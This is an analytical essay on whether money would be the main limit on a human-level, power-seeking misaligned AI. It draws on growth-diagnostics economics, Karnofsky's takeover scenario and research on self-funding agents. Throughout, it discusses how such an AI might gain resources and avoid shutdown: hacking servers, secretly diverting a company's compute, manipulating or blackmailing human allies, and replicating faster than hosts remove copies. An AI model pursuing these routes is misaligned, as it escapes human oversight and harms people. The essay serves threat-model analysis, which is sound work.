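# When money is the main limit on a power-seeking AI

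## What does it mean for money to be the binding constraint?

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers and users intended. Much of the worry about such systems concerns power-seeking, which means acquiring resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. An AI can do this without wanting power as a person might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives an example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The software agents learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers because controlling the blocks helped them win, although controlling resources was not their main objective. Money is also a useful resource in this sense, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats it as one that makes nearly every final goal easier to achieve.

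Researchers disagree about how much power-seeking to expect from real systems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a six-premise argument that power-seeking AI could permanently disempower humanity. He put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to above 10 per cent. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong conceptual arguments but limited experimental evidence, and no public example at the time of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that extra resources can become valuable to a system as means, but add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI need not seek power.

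Suppose an AI system seeks power. It will need chips to run on, people willing to deal with it, hands or machines to do physical work, and money. Which of these limits it most depends on what it can already do. An AI that is strong at software and persuasion, but weak at physical action and without overwhelming technology, may find money the scarcest, because it can plan a purchase and persuade the seller but still has to pay. An AI with different abilities may have plenty of cash but nobody willing to accept it. No single work appears to argue this whole thesis. Its parts lie in separate literatures on how an AI might gain power, bottlenecks in poor economies, and the choice between trade and theft, and combining them requires some definitions.

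### Abilities and inputs

An AI's capability profile is its mix of strengths and weaknesses in software, persuasion, physical action and technology. Software ability includes programming, running computer systems, and intrusion, which means getting into computer systems or accounts without permission. Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do. An AI can act physically if it controls robots or other machines that work on matter. Technological ability is skill at inventing and building new tools. Its extreme form is a decisive technological lead, which means having technology so far ahead of everyone else's that its owner could overpower all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the related term "decisive strategic advantage".

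From here on, a human-level AI means one that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. Such systems might still come to outnumber people and control more resources than they do, as Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, but they start without bodies.

Inputs, including money, are the things an AI draws on to get further. Compute is the computing hardware and running time an AI uses to operate or train. Trust is the willingness of people and institutions to deal with an AI, rely on it or give it authority. One rough measure of trust is the number of counterparties, the people or firms on the other side of a deal. Physical action is work on matter, such as building, moving, guarding or experimenting, whether robots or people do it. It is listed as both an ability and an input because an AI with its own robots can do the work itself,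 while an AI without them has to get somebody else to do it.

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, reaches almost the same list of inputs by a different argument. It names money, allies, compute and robots as what an escaped AI would accumulate. Its main point is that hiding, self-improvement and accumulating resources interfere with one another. An AI in hiding, for example, cannot improve itself through large training runs, because they would make it easier to notice. The post also suggests that an AI in partnership with a billionaire would have an advantage. Such a partner would bring both funds and a respectable name, and inputs often come together in this way.

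Carlsmith's longer list of ways an AI might gain power has eleven entries. Five are resources in the ordinary sense: compute, money, automated infrastructure (factories, laboratories, vehicles, electrical grids), human labour and social influence. The other six are closer to abilities: hacking, technology development, improvement of the AI's own capabilities, coordination among copies, secrecy and destructive capacity. An AI might get most of the five resources in more than one way. It might get compute by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing it. It might get labour through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion, and money by stealing, investing, selling products and services, or gaining influence over wealthy people.

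So an AI could get nearly everything in the inventory by buying it or by other means, and the other means have their own limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and take time to build. How useful hacking skill is depends on the defences of the time. Some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Carlsmith includes the inventory partly to show that even very capable systems that seek power would find it hard to get, and that the outcome depends on the opposition as well as on the AI. In particular, how much money an AI could control depends on where it starts, what it can do and who competes with it.

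### Useful, necessary and binding

An input is useful if more of it would help in some circumstances, and necessary if progress stops without it. It is the binding constraint if it is scarce and more of it would currently raise progress most, while adding other inputs first would gain little or nothing. A bakery with plenty of flour and one small oven needs flour to bake, but another sack wouldn't let it bake more bread. The oven is the binding constraint until the owner buys a second one, after which the flour or the baker's working day may bind instead.

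The shadow price of an input measures how much further an agent would get with one more unit of it. Anything the agent has to spare, like the flour in the bakery, has a shadow price of zero, whatever its market price.

The economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, built a method for advising poor countries on this idea. Standard reform packages had done well in some places and badly in others, and they wanted a way to find the one obstacle that mattered most in a given country. Their central equation describes what happens to welfare, u, when an obstacle to activity j changes in size. They write the size as τⱼ, and a tax is the simplest case:

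du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

The term λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking the obstacle slightly. It is a Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, and it falls to zero once the obstacle stops binding. The sum on the right adds up the side effects. Every activity has a value to society, μˢ, and a value to the people who carry it out, μᵖ. Easing one obstacle can widen or narrow the gap between these values elsewhere in the economy. These side effects are nearly impossible to work out beforehand, so Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to look for the obstacle with the largest λ and start there.

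They also warn against judging an obstacle's importance by its size. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet abolishing the tax may do almost nothing for growth, because firms there see nothing worth investing in. In that case, the high cost of borrowing is not the binding constraint.

The same reasoning applies to a power-seeking AI if we replace welfare with progress toward the AI's goal, and taxes with plain scarcities. Growth diagnosticians ask whether low growth comes from poor returns on investment, from investors' inability to keep the returns, or from costly finance. We can ask the same questions about an AI, in the same order. If more spending would not help because what the AI lacks is not for sale, the problem is poor returns. If investigators would seize whatever it bought, the problem is keeping the returns. A shortage of funds explains the lack of progress only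 if the AI's purchases would help and the AI could keep them.

Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses the method in field projects, looks for an input that is scarce and therefore expensive. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, report from more than a decade of practice that a finance constraint is often hard to disprove. The same difficulty arises with AI, because almost everything costs money, so almost any shortage can look like a shortage of money. The cleanest test is whether the AI would get further with a larger budget and everything else unchanged. Willingness to borrow at a ruinous rate is evidence that money is the binding constraint, and unspent cash is evidence against it.

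### When money binds

Money is the binding constraint on a power-seeking AI when these conditions hold together:

- The inputs it lacks are for sale.
- It cannot get them free by intrusion or persuasion.
- Its funds are small against their price.
- Enough sellers will deal with it.

Money is the binding constraint only if the AI can buy the inputs it lacks, which rules out many cases. An AI can't buy a reputation built over ten years, or get a chip factory this month if nobody has built it yet. Money can ease such shortages only slowly, if at all.

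Stealing isn't necessarily free for an AI, because people can punish theft. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models the choice between buying and stealing as a game. A misaligned AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It moves first, and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people either do nothing or use resources to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example with fines, caps on its electricity and compute, or loss of internet access. The AI's payoffs are Sₐ for unpunished theft, Eₐ for trade and −Pₐ for punished theft, with Sₐ > Eₐ > −Pₐ. Solving the game backwards starts with people's response to theft. If they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, they will punish it. The AI then gets −Pₐ from stealing and Eₐ from trading, so it does better to trade.

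An AI may be able to break into a data centre and still have to pay for compute, because the likely penalty makes stolen hours more expensive than rented ones. "Free" in the list of conditions should therefore mean cheaper than buying once the risk of punishment is counted. Thompson then considers superintelligent systems that no government can punish, which need some other reason to pay, such as competition between rival AIs for the output of people who can move away. A human-level AI is much closer to the opening version of the game, in which sanctions work. Trade in the game means paying in cash, effort or compute, so an AI that can swap its own work directly for what it needs might get by with very little money.

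An AI working inside a company may be able to get compute without breaking in anywhere. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose owners give an autonomous agent computing capacity, which it divides between useful services and an unauthorised task. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot directly enforce the division. The agent pays nothing for the compute it diverts, but diverting it leaves less for useful services. As those services grow scarce, each further unit brings the firm more profit, so an agent with some stake in the firm, perhaps because revenue funds its own compute budget, loses more by diverting another hour. Using free compute now can therefore reduce how much compute the agent can buy later, so whether money is the binding constraint depends on the period considered.

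For money to be the binding constraint, an AI's funds must be small relative to the price of what it needs. This depends on the AI's goal as much as its bank balance, since a thousand dollars is plenty for a system that needs one rented server for a weekend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that power and resources may not be useful enough for an AI to seek in extreme amounts, because behaviour specialised to its goal will typically bring more at the margin than accumulating resources in general. It replies that a massive amount of resources would still promote many open-ended goals better than a moderate amount. Each point seems right for some goals. If a goal is modest and already within reach, more of any input would add nothing, so every shadow price is zero and no input binds. It therefore makes sense to ask which resource limits an AI only when more resources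 would advance its goal.

The remaining condition is that sellers are willing to deal with the AI. This is the easiest condition to forget, because people with money rarely have trouble finding a seller, but an AI might. A bank may refuse to open an account for it, or a landlord may insist on meeting the tenant, however large the deposit. If most sellers behave this way, the AI can't buy more with a larger budget, and trust is the binding constraint.

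### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the logic and are not estimates of any real system's costs. Suppose each unit of an AI's progress takes 1,000 GPU-hours, 40 hours of hired physical work and agreements with two counterparties. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains and runs most large AI models. If GPU-hours rent for $2 each and physical work costs $30 an hour, one unit of progress costs $2,000 in compute and $1,200 in wages, or $3,200 in total.

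Each month the AI has $1M to spend. There are 900 counterparties who will deal with it, 550,000 GPU-hours on offer and 24,000 hours of physical work for hire. Every one of these sets a ceiling on the number of units, and the lowest ceiling decides the outcome:

progress = the smallest of ($ ÷ 3,200), (counterparties ÷ 2), (GPU-hours ÷ 1,000), (hired hours ÷ 40)

The budget is enough for 312 units, rounded down. The available counterparties are enough for 450, the compute for 550 and the hired work for 600. Money is therefore the binding constraint, and its shadow price is one unit per $3,200. The other three inputs have shadow prices of zero, so another hundred counterparties would not let the AI complete more units, even though it cannot complete a unit without two of them.

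If the budget doubles to $2M, the AI could afford 625 units, but it runs out of counterparties at 450. Those 450 units cost $1.44M. Above that amount, the shadow price of money is zero, and the remaining $560,000 goes unspent. The second million dollars therefore buys 138 more units, compared with 312 for the first, and a third million would buy none.

The ceilings change with the AI's abilities. Each row of the table differs from the starting case in one way, unless otherwise noted.

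| Case | Money | Trust | Compute | Physical action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, $1M | 312 | 450 | 550 | 600 | 312, money binds |
| Budget of $2M | 625 | 450 | 550 | 600 | 450, trust binds |
| Free compute through intrusion | 833 | 450 | 550 | 600 | 450, trust binds |
| Strong persuasion: 3,000 counterparties, unpaid helpers | 500 | 1,500 | 550 | 600 | 500, money binds |
| Free compute and strong persuasion together | no ceiling | 1,500 | 550 | 600 | 550, compute binds |
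| Only 300 counterparties | 312 | 150 | 550 | 600 | 150, trust binds |
| Only 8,000 hired hours | 312 | 450 | 550 | 200 | 200, physical action binds |

If the AI can get free compute by breaking into systems, each unit costs only the $1,200 in wages. (The table assumes that the AI gets the same 550,000 GPU-hours as before without paying for them.) The budget would then cover 833 units, but the counterparties allow only 450, which cost $540,000. For this AI, skill at breaking into systems has the same effect as the bigger budget did, and trust limits it just as much.

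Less obviously, strong persuasion can make each extra dollar more useful to the AI while money remains the binding constraint. With 3,000 willing counterparties and helpers who work for free, the AI pays only for compute, at $2,000 a unit, so its $1 million buys 500 units. The shadow price of money rises from one unit per $3,200 to one unit per $2,000. This holds until the AI's budget reaches $1.1 million, when it can buy all the compute on offer.

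An AI with both advantages pays for nothing, so its budget doesn't limit it. It stops at 550 units because no more GPU-hours are available. In the two bottom rows, the AI is worse off than at the start and has money left over. With 300 counterparties, it completes 150 units and spends $480,000. With 8,000 hired hours, it completes 200 units and spends $640,000. More money would not help either AI complete more units, though an observer who saw it raising funds might conclude that it lacked money.

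Relaxing the money constraint can have side effects, like those in the growth equation. Suppose the doubled budget attracts attention, and a third of the counterparties stop dealing with the AI as a result. That leaves 600 counterparties and a ceiling of 300 units, slightly below the 312 the AI managed on half the money. Hausmann and colleagues describe the same thing in economies, where lifting one restriction can make a country poorer if another distortion is severe enough. This matters for an AI that has to stay unnoticed because, as Carlsmith observes, manufacturing and technological development can require infrastructure large enough for people to notice.

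### When one input can replace another

The example assumes that every unit requires inputs in the same fixed proportions, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists call this a Leontief production function. In this case, one input is binding, and more of the others adds nothing. Real agents can usually substitute one input for another to some extent, so the constraint is less clear-cut and more of the other inputs can still help.

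Suppose the AI with $2M, which ran out of counterparties at 450 units, finds a broker who will stand between it and some of the sellers. A unit made through the broker needs one counterparty instead of two, but costs $4,800 instead of $3,200. The AI's best plan is now to make about 362 units directly and 175 through the broker, for a total of about 537, which uses up both the money and the counterparties. When the budget passes $1.44M, the shadow price of money now falls to half its former value, or one unit per $6,400, instead of to zero. It stays there until the budget reaches $2.08M, when the compute on offer runs out.

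Both money and trust now have positive shadow prices. An additional counterparty is worth a quarter of a unit, so the AI would pay up to $1,600 for an introduction to one. Increasing its money by 1 per cent would bring about 3.1 units, while increasing its counterparties by 1 per cent would bring about 2.3. By that measure, adding a single broker has made money the tighter constraint again, although extra money was worthless in this case under fixed proportions.

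Raising the price offered can have a similar effect. In the table's last row, the AI could hire only 8,000 hours of physical work, but that was at $30 an hour. If a wage of $60 attracted as many workers as the AI wanted, a unit would cost $4,400 and the million dollars would buy 227 units, up from 200. Money would then be the limit instead of labour. Many apparent bottlenecks in compute or labour could be relieved this way, and anyone who claims that compute or physical action is the binding constraint should be able to explain why paying more would not secure more of it. Sometimes there is a good explanation, such as that no wage is high enough to get an extra factory built within days.

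The general measure of such flexibility is the elasticity of substitution, which runs from zero, for inputs needed in fixed proportions, to infinity, for inputs that replace each other perfectly. In the standard family of models that holds this elasticity constant, a value below one means that a fixed stock of one input caps progress, however much of the other the agent acquires. At one or above there is no cap, though each further step may require more of the other input than the last. Much of the disagreement over money and AI is about where the pairs of inputs fall on this scale. If money replaces trust poorly, because past some point no payment will persuade a wary bank or supplier to deal with a machine, then even a very rich AI is still limited by the number of people who will deal with it. If the AI can always find one more seller through brokers, fronts and generous terms, more money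 stays useful almost without limit.

Nobody has measured these elasticities for an AI that seeks power, and they surely change with time. Over a single month, the mix of inputs is nearly fixed because contracts are already signed and machines are already in place. Over several years, an AI might redesign its plans to use fewer workers, or build a record of honest dealing that makes sellers easier to find. An input that binds in the short run can become one of several modest costs in the long run, so a claim that money is the main limit on some AI can be tested only if it includes a time period.

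## Why might a human-level AI without a body have to buy what it needs?

Much of Karnofsky's argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) concerns earning and spending money. Earlier writers had worried mainly about superintelligent systems with what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", but Karnofsky thinks human-level systems could win by sheer numbers. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and works out how they might succeed.

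He begins with the computers that train the first human-level AI. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, and once training ends, the same machines can run copies of the result. Karnofsky took his figures from *Biological Anchors*, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI would need. Researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumed that the AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

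10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Next, some copies earn money by trading or developing new technology, and use the income to buy or rent more hardware to run more copies. Others look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions.

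People could still switch off the servers. To prevent this, the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories and build robots or weapons without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could rent the servers and acquire the property. People would officially own it, so the authorities would find it hard to recognise the danger. The AIs could then earn more, buy more property and computing power, and eventually become strong enough to defeat everyone else.

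### How the profile leads to purchases

Each step of Karnofsky's story depends on a different ability of the AI, though he wasn't writing about bottlenecks. Its software skill lets it earn money, because its copies can do the work of highly paid programmers, scientists and traders. Its persuasiveness lets it recruit helpers and find people willing to sell to it. Some sellers need little persuading, since, as Karnofsky observes, customers generally don't have to appear in person to rent server time from Amazon. Buying a warehouse is harder, and the AI might need a human ally to sign the papers.

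An AI without a body can't install a server, pour concrete or guard a gate. It could operate robots remotely, but only if somebody has already built them and connected them to a network. Otherwise it has to find people to do the work, and most people expect to be paid.

Without a decisive technological lead, the AI also has to pay roughly what everyone else pays. It can't invent a replacement for the chip industry, so it competes with companies and governments for the same chips. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a 2022 forum essay that works through Karnofsky's post, suggests that if people see human-level AI coming, they may bid up the prices of computing power, scientists, energy, raw materials and land before it arrives.

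Computing power, probably the AI's largest expense, is for sale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. This was about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Yet OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

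### How the figures of 2022 have aged

Karnofsky called his calculation a simplified example, and he deliberately chose an early date for human-level AI, 2036, when Cotra's report had centred on the 2050s. That date no longer looks early, because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report.

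The retrospective attributes most of the error to one input, the yearly gain in training efficiency from better algorithms. Cotra expected a gain of about 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. As a result, effective compute (computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of Cotra's model, the model gave a date of about 2030.

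If human-level AI is developed earlier, there will probably be fewer copies, because the number depends on how much hardware was used for training. Karnofsky noted that a later date would make his numbers larger. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms cut that to 10²⁹ FLOP but didn't change the compute needed to run each copy, the hardware used for training could run 30 million copies for a year, a tenth of his figure. No known training run has come close to either amount. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Karnofsky's assumption is 2,000 times that. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and would take nearly five more years to reach his assumption at that pace.

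Other estimates start from the hardware companies already have. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could run on tasks that its models could already do. It put the output of OpenAI's models at about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, then compared this with a person's working day in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 240,000 tokens a day, and implied 80 million digital workers. The second used software tasks of known length, where OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a day's work, and implied 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

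Karnofsky's figure is therefore at the top of the range for 2025, and those digital workers could do only some of what people do. Forecasts for the next few years are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, using 6 per cent of its computing resources.

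### Whether the copies can pay for themselves

Karnofsky's loop of earning and expansion depends more on the cost of each copy than on the starting number of copies. He assumed that a human-level AI would be cheap to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why the first ones might not be. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task, a method called inference scaling. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Each tenfold increase in computation may also multiply the cost of using the system by up to ten. Ord thinks there could be an initial period when human-level AI costs more than the equivalent human labour.

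*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* uses a 2021 price of $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, Karnofsky's training run would cost $10 trillion, or about a tenth of world GDP, but each copy would cost only $3.60 an hour to run. For a rough calculation, suppose each copy can earn $50 an hour, the lower end of the $50 to $100 that Epoch AI gives for a software engineer. Suppose also that the AI spends everything it earns on renting copies, that each round of earning and spending takes a month, and that wages and prices stay the same.

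| Computation per task | Cost of one copy per hour | Copies that one copy's pay can rent | Time to grow from 1,000 copies to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Karnofsky assumed | $3.60 | 13.9 | 3 months |
| 10 times as much | $36 | 1.4 | 22 months |
| 100 times as much | $360 | 0.14 | Never |

On Karnofsky's assumption, the AI is briefly short of money at first. At $36 an hour, money could limit its growth for almost two years, and a gift early in that period would save it months. At $360 an hour, the copies can't cover their own costs, so the AI would depend on outside money, and each new copy would add to its losses.

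Evidence from 2025 supports the lower cost estimates in the table, at least for work that AI can already do. Epoch AI estimated that it would cost $1 to $10 for GPT-5 to complete a software task that took a person an hour. Computing has also become cheaper since 2021. Ord's concern still applies to tasks that AI can't yet do, since a system may need to compute for a very long time to manage the hardest parts of a job.

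### Whether anyone could employ them

The table also assumes that every new copy finds paid work. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* doubts that this could happen quickly. It imagines a manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly has 100, 1,000 or a million extra staff. Somebody has to decide what they all do, who reports to whom, and how to keep them out of each other's way. A thousand robot labourers in a mine might be fairly easy to manage, but a thousand office workers have to do things in the right order and give customers and regulators consistent answers.

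The essay also describes what might make the problem easier. Scientific research may divide into many separate projects that need little management. Firms could adapt over the years as weaker systems arrive, and more capable AIs could supervise the others. These seem like good reasons to expect adaptation eventually, but they don't help much if the AI population grows a thousandfold in three months.

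Even useful research can take a long time to bring in money. A new medicine needs trials and approval, and according to the essay it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from invention to market. A phone app might take weeks or months. The first company with human-level AI might have only six months to two years before its rivals catch up. The essay suggests that the company could raise money against its inventions by borrowing or selling shares.

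Whether money is the main limit depends on which of the two kinds of delay the AI faces. An AI that has discovered a valuable drug but can't sell it for 12 years is short of money, and a loan would let it rent chips now. But if the AI has run out of customers, a loan would only pay for more copies of itself that have no work to do.

The essay calls Karnofsky's feedback loop "ill-specified", partly because turning money into chips or power plants takes time and gives people a chance to interfere. It still finds his conclusion plausible and doesn't treat it as depending on hundreds of millions of copies. If that's right, the AI's bills could be much smaller. At $3.60 an hour each, 100 million copies would cost over $3 trillion a year, but 10,000 would cost about $315 million. An AI whose plan needed only 10,000 copies might have enough money quite early.

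### Turning money into results

Money would be of limited use to an AI if the AI found it as hard to turn into results as people often do. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX. Blue Origin was much better funded for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane with the resources of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley, who had far more money.

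According to one argument about wealth after advanced AI, such cases occur because hiring is difficult. Exceptional people are rare, and an employer without similar talent may not recognise them. Many also care about things other than pay. A mathematician who loves elegant proofs may refuse to check somebody's software, even for a large salary. AI that can replace human labour would remove much of this difficulty, because anyone who can afford the chips could run another copy of the best system. The copy wouldn't turn down dull work to pursue a vocation, although its safety training might make it refuse some requests. Money would therefore buy results more easily than it does today.

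An AI that wants to expand can turn money into skilled labour by renting more chips, because it already knows what its own copies can do. But its competitors can do the same, and as the number of equally capable systems grows, employers will pay less for each one's work. If competition cut the copies' pay from $50 to $5 an hour, the AI would need 22 months instead of three to reach a million copies, even at the low running cost of $3.60 an hour. By the same argument, people who start without capital would find it much harder to rise through their own work, and so would an AI.

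Cheap copies also don't help when the AI needs a particular person's consent. If one electrician refuses to work for it, the AI can probably hire another. But it may have no alternative if the only official who can approve a power connection refuses, or if the engineer who runs a facility objects to its plans. These people may have loyalties or principles that no payment would overcome.

### Ways to avoid paying

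The skills that help the AI earn and spend money can also help it do without money. This is the main problem with inferring from its profile that money will be the limit. Karnofsky lists several ways AIs could get resources without paying for them. They could win allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. They could secretly use the servers of the company that runs them, or make a deal with a government. If people had already given them control of drones and other military equipment, they could use it to defend territory.

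Even if an AI recruits people for free, the things they buy for it still cost money. In Karnofsky's story, the allies rent servers and acquire property, and the AIs give them inventions or instructions for making money. A $1 million donation would run about 32 copies of the AI for a year at $3.60 an hour each. The AI would need a great many such donors, or a few very rich ones, to run millions of copies.

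An ally who helps the AI now in return for a promised position later is in effect lending to it, and gets nothing if the AI fails to gain power. The ally must also trust an AI that is willing to overthrow humanity to keep its word. Threats can work without that trust, but they give the victim a strong reason to go to the police.

Secret use of a company's servers is a more serious exception, because it could provide a huge amount of computing power. Karnofsky imagines AIs that appear to be working hard for the company while they use its server farm as their headquarters. As long as the deception lasted, more money would do little to increase their computing power. They might still want a base elsewhere in case the company found out, and one way he describes to get one is to send money to outside bank accounts and use it to buy property and servers. They would then have to cover the running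 costs themselves. Ord points out that a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, still has to pay to run the model, and the same would apply to an AI that copied itself to rented machines.

### Where AIs are common and where they are rare

How much an AI can get without paying depends on how widely people already use AI. Karnofsky describes two cases. In one, people create huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable. The AIs take part in important business decisions and may operate cars, robots and military drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together.

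Money seems unlikely to be the main limit there. The AIs already have computing power, and those that operate robots are no longer weak at physical action. They mainly need to coordinate and find somewhere safe from shutdown, which a government might provide. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* predicts that rivalry between the United States and China will push both towards hardened research sites with their own power supplies. A site built to protect an AI from foreign spies could also protect it from oversight, and outsiders might not be able to tell which was happening.

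In the other case, people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts making money to pay for more servers. This might look like a group of people renting computers to run trading strategies.

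This AI starts with no resources, so it soon needs money to grow. Its labour should be well paid, because few other systems can do the same work. Karnofsky notes that it would have little competition for server space. Each dollar would therefore buy a lot, though the AI would have little money at first.

The world of 2026 looks more like the first case, although its AIs can't yet do everything a skilled remote worker can. OpenAI's products alone serve around a billion people, and Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is in use outside the leading laboratories. Neither of Karnofsky's cases covers an AI that escaped into this world. It would lose the resources its developer had given it and have to compete with many other AIs for work and with many other customers for chips. It might then earn only slightly more than its running costs, leaving it very little for anything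 else.

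## Can AI agents earn enough to pay their own way?

An AI that gets no money from its developer or a rich ally has to earn at least as much as it costs to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express this as a break-even condition for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

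R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected, or average, value. The costs on the right cover the same period. C_inf is the cost of inference, the computation a model does each time it produces an answer. C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services, C_cloud is the cost of rented servers and storage, and C_tx is the cost of transaction fees. C_retry is the money lost on failed attempts. Because the condition concerns averages, an agent that meets it can still run out of money in a bad month, so Qu and colleagues expect it to keep a reserve.

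Their paper cites a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. It also cites MiniMax's report that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, which comes to $168 for a week of continuous operation. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 left.

The two figures come from different systems, so combining them doesn't show whether either system could pay its own way. The blog agent may have cost much more or less than $168 to run, and M2.5 might earn nothing by writing blogs. But a single agent with these earnings and this running cost would have a thin margin. It would lose money if the running cost rose to $1.20 an hour. Even at $1 an hour, it would need more than five weeks to save enough to run a second copy for one week.

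Qu and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need to be good at most jobs or earn money all the time. It could survive on one profitable niche, or on a few good periods if it does little and spends little in between. They accept that high costs help explain why no fully self-sufficient agents exist yet, but expect falling costs to make more kinds of work profitable.

### A host can stop an agent that has money

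Breaking even is only one step towards independence. Qu and colleagues describe four levels, each of which adds an ability to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out tasks with accounts and computing power from a human sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine or closes its account |
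| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies of itself on other machines | Hosts remove copies faster than it can start them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its methods and code as conditions change | No single company or authority |

An agent at Level 2 pays its own bills, but it still depends on the company that owns its server. Even if the agent had $1 million, the company could shut it down immediately. More money would help only if the agent could use it to move elsewhere before that happened.

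Moving elsewhere defines Level 3. Qu and colleagues' condition for surviving this way is that the agent starts new copies faster than other people remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). If an agent starts three copies a week and hosts remove two, it gains one a week. Each copy needs a server, so money can help the agent start copies faster, as long as sellers of computing power don't ask for proof of identity that it can't provide.

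The paper argues that the technical parts of a Level 4 agent already exist separately, which is much weaker than showing that they work together. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that small errors build up over long tasks, and that self-modifying agents can get worse at things they could do before. The agents they describe have fixed goals that developers choose, such as staying in operation or earning revenue, so they aren't necessarily misaligned, but a misaligned agent would have the same costs.

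### Freelance work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid online work AI agents can do from start to finish. According to Scale AI's results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork. They include architectural plans, animations, data analysis and web applications. The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours, and the mean price was $632.60.

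Human judges compare each agent's work with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In the 2025 paper, the best agent achieved 2.5 per cent. The newest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The best rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year.

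We can roughly estimate an agent's income from these rates if we assume that clients pay the original price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and that an agent's chance of success doesn't depend on the price. The testers capped how much an agent could spend on each project, so we can also calculate the most it would spend per success.

| Agent | Success rate | Average pay per attempt | Most it could spend per attempt | Most it could spend per success |
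|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | $949 |

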